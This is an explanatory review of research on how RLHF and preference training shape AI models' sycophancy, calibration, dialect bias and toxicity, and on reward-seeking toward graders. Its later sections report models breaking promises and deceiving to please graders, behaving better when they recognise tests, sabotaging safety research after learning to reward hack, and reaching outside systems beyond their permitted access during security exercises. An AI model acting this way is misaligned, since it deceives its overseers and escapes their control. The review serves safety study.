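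### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) studied how sycophancy affects people. It first measured how often 11 models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, affirmed what users had done or planned to do. It reports that the models did so 49% more often than people on average.

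That figure summarises three sets of prompts. On requests for general advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more than people, who did so 39% of the time. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The researchers had picked only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human figure was 0%. On statements that described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 49, so the overall figure seems to be a difference in percentage points.

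For the advice requests and harmful acts, the percentages cover only answers that clearly took a side. A typical model took a side on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements about harmful acts, so an endorsement rate of 47% means it endorsed about one in ten of all the statements. That is still a lot of support for acts such as forgery.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves as the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their conduct. In the third, people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. The table compares people who were affirmed with people who were criticised.

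| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the relationship meant taking steps such as apologising or changing one's own behaviour. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Neither a friendly tone nor the supposed source of the reply significantly changed these effects.

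People nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming AI more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair". The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may help explain the effect, since people who ask about a quarrel usually give only their own side.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The differences could therefore come from affirmation making people more stubborn, criticism making them more conciliatory, or both. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some people who became surer of themselves may have been right. The study also asked people what they would do shortly after a single conversation, and did not check whether they later apologised.

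The study also does not show that RLHF made the models sycophantic. All 11 were finished products, and the researchers did not test any of them before and after that stage of training. The experiments do supply the other half of the argument. If people rate affirmation more highly when it makes them less fair to others, a developer who trains on such ratings is rewarding affirmation, and by the covariance formula the model will probably affirm users more.

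### Replies and follow-up studies

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* that July, the biologist Shaoshuai Meng called sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference". That is a plausible reading of the wider literature, but Cheng and colleagues had not tested it. Meng also questioned the comparison with people, arguing that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk to each other in real life, where they are often sycophantic too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). A friend might well take your side against a flatmate when strangers on Reddit would not.

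In a response also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accepted that no single human baseline is right, since people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because many users see AI as a source of neutral outside opinion, and they got similar results with paid crowdworkers. It is not yet known whether friends would be as affirming as the models. The criticism concerns how sycophantic the models are and does not affect the three experiments on people.

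Telling users about the problem does not seem to solve it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) recruited 2,800 people to discuss a dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others also read about the harm this can do. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how it influenced them. A longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), reports that sycophantic AI can also affect how people experience each other's company.

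### Whether newer models agree less

Developers have had strong reasons to reduce sycophancy since 2025, and some models now rarely show it in tests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on messages written to elicit undeserved agreement. Sycophancy rates ranged from 0.2% to 48%, with several Claude models close to zero. All of these models had been through post-training, so the wide range suggests that developers can largely control this kind of sycophancy.

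Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles were synthetic, but assistants with memory store similar information about their users. OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

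Evidence on advice is less encouraging. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, gave more considerations for what a user was inclined to do than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage Willison quoted on his weblog in May 2026. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, the science writer Губайловский describes a Stanford study in which nearly half of language models' known weaknesses had disappeared, typically within 16 months, but three had grown, including agreeing with users.

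These findings are compatible if models have become better at rejecting false statements than at telling people unwelcome things about their own lives. Developers can often check whether a statement is false and reward a model for rejecting it. There is usually no such check for whether someone was unfair to their sister, so training on questions like that has to rely more on what people or AI judges approve of.

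Developers can also overcorrect. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations. With an ordinary prompt, they were often sycophantic and rarely cold. Instructing them to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but it also made seven significantly colder towards users. Someone who has just described a bereavement may need comfort before correction, and an instruction to be accurate doesn't specify when to comfort first.

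## Truthfulness, confidence and bias before and after RLHF

Labelers who reward agreement usually don't mean to. Their choices can also unintentionally change how often a model tells the truth, how sure it sounds and how it treats different groups of people.

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) measured five such traits at each stage of training. The researchers fine-tuned each of four base models, Llama-7B and three Pythia models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), on about 100,000 replies that Anthropic's crowdworkers had preferred. They then trained two versions of each resulting SFT model, one with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and one with DPO. The table shows average changes from the base models to the final versions.

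| Trait | Test | Average change | Stage most responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgment | Say whether an act is wrong (983 wrong acts) | 31% fewer missed | All stages helped |
| Toxicity | Continue sentences that tend to provoke toxic text | Negligible | SFT raised it slightly, PPO and DPO lowered it |
| Stereotyping | Agree or disagree with 1,152 stereotyped statements | Agreement up 150% | SFT |
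| Truthfulness | Pick the true answer to 817 questions | Accuracy down 25% | SFT |
| Privacy | Withhold personal details | Leaks up 12% | PPO and DPO |

These are relative changes. The share of wrong acts that the models missed, for example, fell from 57% to about 39%.

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training with PPO or DPO can have opposite effects on toxicity. Highly toxic replies made up 5.7% of those crowdworkers preferred and 8.6% of those they rejected. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the preferred replies, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO also use the contrast with the rejected replies, which were usually worse.

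Moral judgment was the only trait that clearly improved, and that improvement may have the same cause as the increase in stereotyping. Both tests use yes-or-no questions. A "yes" to a stereotyped statement always counts as biased, and a "yes" to whether an act is wrong is always correct, because the researchers included no innocent acts. A model that had only learned to say yes more often would therefore look both more prejudiced and more ethical. Li and colleagues suspect that stereotyping rose because training on helpfulness made the models agree with users. That tendency could also explain the improvement in moral judgment.

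In the privacy test, the researchers gave models several people's details, told them to keep the details private, and then asked for one of those details. After PPO or DPO, the models were more likely to comply with the latest request. Users often want this, but here complying meant breaking an earlier instruction.

### Why truthfulness fell here and rose in InstructGPT

The fall in truthfulness seems to contradict InstructGPT's gain on the same test, TruthfulQA. That gain came entirely from reinforcement learning, whereas in the models Li and colleagues trained, PPO and DPO did not make up for what supervised fine-tuning had lost.

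The training data may explain part of this. InstructGPT learned from answers people wrote, while the Pythia and Llama models learned from replies that a language model wrote and crowdworkers preferred. A preferred reply can still be false, and fine-tuning on it trains the model to repeat the falsehood. Model size may matter too, since the smallest InstructGPT did not become more truthful either.

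The tests also differed. InstructGPT wrote its own answers, so it could score better by avoiding false claims, whereas the other models had to pick the true answer from four or five options. But multiple choice can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI used it for GPT-4 and saw the opposite result. GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the version after RLHF was much better. OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained test questions, which could have inflated the improvement.

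No study has varied the data, the test and model size separately. But preference training clearly has no fixed effect on truthfulness. It probably helps most when the model has already learned the correct answer and the labels reward giving it.

### How sure a model sounds

Two models that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly can still differ in how well their confidence indicates to users which answers may be wrong. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

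| Model | Confidence | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| Calibrated | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 100 | 70 |

A user who double-checks the calibrated model's 50 doubtful answers will find 25 of its 30 mistakes. The overconfident model gives no hint about where to look. Researchers often measure the difference with

expected calibration error = average gap between confidence and accuracy, over groups of answers with similar confidence

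which is zero for the first model and 20 percentage points for the second. A low error isn't enough to make confidence useful, however. A model that claimed 70% confidence in every answer would also have an error of zero, and its user still wouldn't know which answers to check.

OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, using the probability the model gave to each option. The base model was highly calibrated. OpenAI reported that post-training "hurts calibration significantly", even though average exam scores hardly changed.

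The exact solution to the RLHF problem suggests one reason calibration can worsen. Suppose a calibrated base model gives one answer a probability of 70% and the other 30%, and the reward model scores the first answer 1 point higher. At an optimisation strength of 1, the odds of the first answer rise from 2.3 to 6.3, so its probability becomes 86%. At a strength of 2, it becomes 95%. If the reward model favours the likelier answer on every such question, whether or not it is correct, the model will still be right only 70% of the time. Li and colleagues found a related narrowing in their own models, whose text became more predictable after supervised fine-tuning and usually more so after PPO or DPO. OpenAI compared GPT-4 only before and after all of post-training, so its results don't show which stage made calibration worse.

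Most users never see these probabilities and have to rely on the model's written answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) prompted models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. They compared two SFT models with versions trained further with PPO or DPO. The SFT models' ratings varied widely, while the later versions' ratings were nearly always high.

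Reward models seem to be partly responsible for the overconfidence. Researchers added a high confidence rating to one copy of an answer and a low rating to another. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. A policy can therefore raise its score by expressing more confidence without giving better answers.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they retrained the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, this cut the calibration error by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary PPO, and accuracy rose by 2.7 points. The other remedy adjusts the reward during training:

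adjusted reward = reward + 2 × (reward − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above the recent average earns another 0.8 points if the model is 90% confident, and an answer 1 point below the average loses 0.8. Both methods reduced overconfidence, so RLHF need not cause as much of it as it usually does. But they reward confidence in answers the reward model likes. If it likes a persuasive falsehood, the model still gains by being sure of it.

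Developers now publish little that would show whether newer models have the same problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. They also cite a reason to expect overconfidence. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points more on average than admitting uncertainty. The incentive to guess would remain even if developers replaced every labeler with a program that checks answers.

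### What a model says about a group and how it judges its members

Labelers can spot an insult to African Americans much more easily than they can notice that a model rates someone lower because of their dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested for both kinds of prejudice in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in *Nature*. To test for the covert kind, they used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a version in standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its pair begins "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, they measured how likely a model was to describe the writer of each version as, for example, intelligent or lazy. They also ran tests on unpaired tweets with different meanings. To test for overt prejudice, they named the racial group instead.

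The researchers compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it, to see what the feedback changed. The table gives the favourability, on a scale from −2 to 2, of the five adjectives that each model most strongly linked to African Americans or their dialect.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the group | 0.22 | 1.05 |
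| Text in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the first change is statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides a model's racism without reducing it. They point out that common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in other ways besides human feedback, so the comparison is suggestive but doesn't isolate its effect.

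Covert prejudice could affect decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Most of the models had no training on human feedback, so these results don't show how RLHF affects the prejudice.

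Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, ran the cleaner test by training models themselves. They applied three preference-training methods, including DPO, to Llama 3 8B, mostly using Anthropic's comparisons. For each personality trait they calculated

association = average of ln(probability of the trait after dialect text / probability after standard text)

so a positive score links the trait to African American English. The base model linked both very unfavourable and very favourable traits to the dialect, and neutral ones to standard English. All three methods left this pattern in place. On texts with matching meanings, DPO raised the scores by an average of 0.175, which makes a trait about 19% more likely after dialect text relative to standard text. But most traits moved by similar amounts, so their order changed little. When supervised fine-tuning came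 first, the average shift was only 0.053. Overt associations changed more, although the researchers had few racial terms to test and so measured them less precisely.

*Aligning to What?* originally reported in its abstract that RLHF mostly worsened both kinds of bias or left them about the same. The 2025 version calls the changes marginal, which fits the numbers better. Training on comparisons translated into African American English moved the scores further towards the dialect but kept the same general pattern. Llama 3 Instruct, which went through Meta's much longer post-training, came closest to treating favourable and unfavourable traits alike, but it linked nearly all of them to standard English.

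These experiments support the idea that preference training changes what a model says about a group more than how it judges the group's members, but they don't show that it must. Barnhart and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, on data not meant to address dialect, so the lack of change is not very surprising.

Newer models still show the prejudice. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models, including DeepSeek-V3, rate paired tweets on 12 traits. The models rated the dialect versions worse on traits such as intelligence and politeness, and the gap grew when they saw both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants. Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gap further. Developers may have trained models to be careful when a prompt names a race but not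 when it names a dialect, which would reconcile this result with the finding that models speak well of African Americans when a prompt names them.

To reduce covert bias directly, Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but not consistently when it compared them.

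Models can also answer differently depending on how users reveal their identity. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B on sensitive topics such as race and politics. The models refused more often when a user claimed to be a Black man. They almost never refused when the request was in African American English instead, but their answers were more negative in tone. The researchers used a single short instruction for each dialect, so the instruction's slangy wording may account for some of the difference. They also cite research showing that reward models often scored text in African American English lower and were about 4% less accurate on it. If that finding holds, RLHF may reinforce the bias as well as fail to remove it.

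### Whether training removes toxicity or bypasses it

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked inside GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, to see what preference training had changed. Each layer of the model stores thousands of vectors that make certain words more likely, and the text so far determines how strongly the model uses each one. The researchers found 128 vectors that promote toxic language. Subtracting just one from the model's internal state lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

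They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless text, and the score fell to 0.208. The toxic vectors were almost unchanged. Many tiny changes elsewhere had shifted the model's internal state so that it used these vectors less, which means DPO bypassed the capacity for toxic text without removing it.

Lee and other researchers later found this account incomplete. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models. In each original model, they set the toxic vectors to their post-DPO activity levels and changed nothing else. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, but only 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The rest of the effect came from small shifts across the whole network. After DPO, slightly over half the neurons pushed less towards toxicity and the others pushed more,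 with a modest net reduction.

The newer study explains the bypass differently but gives no reason to think DPO erased the capacity. In all four models, the stored vectors were nearly identical before and after training. Both studies used program-generated pairs of texts, so they show what a preference-training method does but not what human labels add.

A model that helps moderators has to recognise abuse, so keeping the capacity is not a fault in itself. The bypass also worked beyond the training data, since models trained on Wikipedia prompts became less toxic on prompts chosen to elicit toxic text. But this kind of suppression can be fragile, and Lee and colleagues showed that someone with access to a model's weights can undo it.

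## Whether good behaviour rests on what the grader is thought to reward

A model can stop producing toxic text and still be able to produce it. Whether a capable model uses an unwanted ability may depend on its estimate of what people want, or of what will earn a high grade. These motives differ but lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls the second motive reward-seeking. It defines this as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model used in training, a program that marks a test, or a monitor that watches a released model. A reward-seeking model may value the grade for its own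 sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training that would change the model.

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. A coding model that habitually skips difficult tests is hacking its reward, but it may have no concept of a grader, just as the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object had none. A reward-seeker, by contrast, may never cheat if it expects its grader to notice.

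### Why ordinary tests cannot separate the two

Suppose a developer thinks a model is as likely to be seeking reward as to be trying to do what people intend, and the model then passes a thousand tests of honesty. By Bayes' rule,

odds of reward-seeking after the tests = odds before × P(passing if seeking reward) / P(passing if trying to do what people intend)

If the model can tell that the tests reward honesty, both probabilities are close to 1, so the odds stay even however many tests it passes.

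Training has the same limitation. When a model has learned the wrong goal, developers usually add cases in which the right and wrong goals lead to different actions. In one well-known experiment, an agent learned to run to the right-hand end of a game level because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. Moving the coin exposes that mistake. But if a model aims for the grader's approval and correctly predicts what the grader will approve, it gets every such case right, so training never penalises it.

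A model can score well even if it behaves differently when it is being tested. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study of four training environments with built-in loopholes, models learned tricks such as appearing safe only in situations that looked like tests. In some cases their ordinary performance scores stayed the same or improved.

Reading a model's written reasoning helps detect behaviour aimed at the grader, but it misses some cases. Højmark and colleagues examined two checkpoints (copies saved during training) of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, they must therefore have taken such actions without reasoning about graders in writing.

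An alternative is to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. This sometimes works. When a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number and the prompt contained a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones, the checkpoint answered 4. But other models suspected they were being tested. GPT-5.5 recognised one such conflict as a test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, though an ordinary test would have counted its answer as evidence of good intentions.

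### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To avoid this problem, Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs by fine-tuning. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, from an imaginary world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code and OpenAI's leaders insist on another. They then trained the models to predict this text, as in pretraining. The documents describe what each party prefers but never how AI models respond, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

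The researchers made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and that the leaders prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then did the same coding tasks, with no reminder of the documents in the prompt. The measure is

grader gap = share of answers with comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops

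If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second uses them 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leaders would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero.

The test has to make the model believe that two parties want opposite things. In early trials, the researchers changed beliefs about only one party at a time, and the measure failed even on models they had trained to please a known party. One such model, trained to please OpenAI's leaders, learned from the documents that EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leaders must endorse the law, so it used comprehensions to please them. Similarly, a model that wanted to help users might follow the grader's preferences as a clue to what users want. It has much less reason to do so if it also believes that users want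 the opposite.

A gap in percentage points is hard to compare between tasks, because a model that already uses comprehensions 95% of the time has little room to use them more. When averaging results, the researchers therefore used

gap in log-odds = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. A rise from 50% to 59% multiplies the odds by 1.4, while a rise from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11.

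### How the gap grew during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3. They used three choices of coding style that make no practical difference to the user, such as single or double quotation marks. The parties included the grader, OpenAI's leaders, users and, as a control, an invented EU law. They needed 36 fine-tuned models for each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions.

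Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever other party the researchers compared it with. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only become better at learning from documents, those gaps should have grown too. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on some of the other tests.

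Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also used documents about honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to complete its task. The table shows how often the early and late checkpoints broke the promise, with about 300 attempts in each condition.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion and leaders want honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leaders want completion | Ratio of the odds |
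|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Before this fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition. Believing that OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty hardly restrained it, but believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its word. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports.

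A more charitable interpretation of these results is that a model might reasonably treat the grader as better evidence of what the company wants than its leaders' statements, because the company built the grader. That could explain a preference for double quotation marks. It is a less convincing explanation for broken promises, because the late checkpoint sometimes recognised the conflict. In one transcript, it wrote that the leaders treated any deception as a failure, described its own plan as "explicit deception", and went ahead because it expected the grader to run the tests. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

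### How far to trust the measurement

A useful measure should be high for models known to seek reward. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks with flawed grading. Both had learned to change the tests instead of solving the problems. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 86 in Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b had learned to hack more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

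The documents never mentioned the cheating the models had learned, so the larger gap seems to reflect a broader sensitivity to graders. The figures above cover one style feature in short programs. When the researchers averaged all three features on each of four coding tests, the models trained to hack still generally showed larger gaps than the originals. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the test with the promise, where the results were very uncertain. Even the original gpt-oss-120b, which is a finished product rather than a checkpoint from the middle of training, had a 33-point gap.

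The researchers also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version and the original model's lean towards the grader. That explanation is plausible, but it also means the measure can miss a moderate tendency to put users first.

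A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. Models often failed to recall the documents in more complicated tasks, and the researchers had to revise their method extensively before it gave reliable results. Fine-tuning may also have changed the models in ways unrelated to the intended beliefs. A more capable model might realise that its new beliefs are false and hide how it would otherwise act.

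The bigger limitation for RLHF is that the o3 checkpoints had not been through safety training, and the run was aimed at capabilities, not at satisfying human labelers. The results therefore show that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but not that RLHF does so. Højmark and colleagues tested only one training run, but they expect the effect to depend on the setting. A model trained on people's ratings of conversations might be most sensitive to its graders in chat, and one trained on programming might be most sensitive when writing code.

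### Training on beneficial traits

A month earlier, OpenAI had published more encouraging evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding good conduct in some situations improves it in others. They listed 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A language model then wrote realistic conversations to test each trait in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. It also wrote criteria for a good response. For example, a conversation might call for correcting an unsupported medical claim or introducing a risky software update in stages.

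The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. The baseline used only OpenAI's standard mixture of reinforcement learning data. The other model used the same mixture, but with 5% replaced by conversations about beneficial traits. Because both models received the same amount of training, the researchers could separate the effect of the traits from the effect of more reinforcement learning.

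On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored an average of 0.61 and the baseline 0.41. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, safety and health. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model was significantly worse on three evaluations.

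The gains also carried over between fields. A model for which the 5% consisted only of conversations about health beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations. Its score on a test of whether models cheat when a coding task is impossible rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where higher means less cheating. A version trained without any conversations about health or science still improved on health evaluations.

The reward mattered more than the conversations used in training. Rewarding beneficial traits improved results on seven of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding general helpfulness and instruction-following on the same conversations significantly improved none. Early RLHF labels mostly rewarded helpfulness. More of the same reward may add little honesty or caution, but rewarding those traits specifically can help.

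Refusals explain only part of the improvement. The trait-trained model refused more often than the baseline, both on the alignment evaluations (23.9% of requests compared with 13.2%) and in everyday chats (2.7% compared with 1.5%). But it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only the questions that both models answered. It also matched or beat the baseline on science questions, competition mathematics, programming and instruction-following.

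### Resistance to harmful training

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the good behaviour with a prompt that told the models to give bad medical advice. The baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell by 0.25, while the trait-trained model's fell by 0.12. Both models responded about equally well to a prompt that encouraged careful advice, so the trait-trained model had not become harder to steer in general.

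Next, they fine-tuned models on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. Earlier research had found that training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can cause others, an effect called emergent misalignment. The table shows how much each score fell.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
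| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned to give worse medical advice almost as readily as the comparison model, but the damage spread much less beyond medical advice. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided the same protection, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

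### Whether reward-seeking could produce the same scores

A reward-seeking model could have produced most of these results. Suppose it learns from conversations about health that its graders now value honesty and caution. If it expects other graders to have similar tastes, it will also become more honest when it writes code. The transfer between fields would then come from a general belief about graders. The comparison with the helpfulness reward does not rule this out, because the model would have learned nothing new from that reward about what graders value.

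Resistance to harmful fine-tuning also doesn't show whether a model has generally good motives or seeks reward. A model that gives bad medical answers after fine-tuning but behaves well elsewhere might have good motives and a bad habit limited to medicine, or it might seek reward and have concluded that bad answers are wanted in medicine, without changing its other beliefs about graders.

Scores on different alignment tests are weakly correlated across OpenAI's models, with an average correlation of 0.11. Jagadeesh and colleagues take this as a sign that the tests partly measure shared traits. But a model that is better at recognising what a grader rewards would also score higher on many of the tests.

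Of the 53 evaluations, 16 used data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of these. This is the best evidence that the model was not performing only for tests. But its average gain on the 16 was 3.6 percentage points, compared with an implied 11.5 or so on the other 37. The smaller gain could mean that the model behaved better when it recognised a test, or that real requests gave the baseline fewer chances to misbehave. Jagadeesh and colleagues say they cannot rule out awareness of evaluation as part of the explanation.

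If a model assumes that somebody might be grading it at any time, even its behaviour on real requests can't show whether it is seeking reward. A reward-seeker that assumed this would behave well in ordinary use, and its users would benefit. It would become dangerous when it believed that nobody was checking, or that the grader would approve of something its user would not.

### Good behaviour in chat but not in agentic tasks

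In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found that training can also improve behaviour in one setting and leave it almost unchanged in another. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at around the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research.

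The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and takes actions. A developer who tested it only in chat would have thought that RLHF had solved the problem.

This experiment comes closer to testing RLHF than the o3 results do, because the researchers compared behaviour before and after RLHF. But the split in behaviour doesn't prove that the model was seeking reward. It may have learned separate habits for chat and agentic work, without any beliefs about graders. The researchers also deliberately supplied knowledge of cheating and used flawed environments, so the experiment is better evidence that this behaviour can happen than of how often it does.

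Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using a wider range of situations in the RLHF training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat but mostly doesn't develop the wider misbehaviour. One explanation is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to see itself as acting against its developers.

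*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three such remedies: inoculation prompting, mixing harmless data into the training, and further fine-tuning on good behaviour. After each one, a model could look well behaved in standard tests but still misbehave broadly in particular contexts, which were hard to predict.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to give models permission to reward hack through synthetic documents instead of prompts. The models seemed to believe that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour, but learning to hack still made them significantly more misaligned. The same problem could affect the contrastive test, which uses similar documents. A model may state an implanted belief without always acting on it, so a model that knows the documents but shows no grader gap may still seek reward.

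### Anthropic's 2026 security incidents

Real incidents have since shown that ordinary tests may reveal little. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

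In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not. Further tests cast doubt on Anthropic's initial view that these statements reflected what the model believed. When researchers edited the record to make the real-world setting clearer, the model acknowledged more risk but largely continued as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

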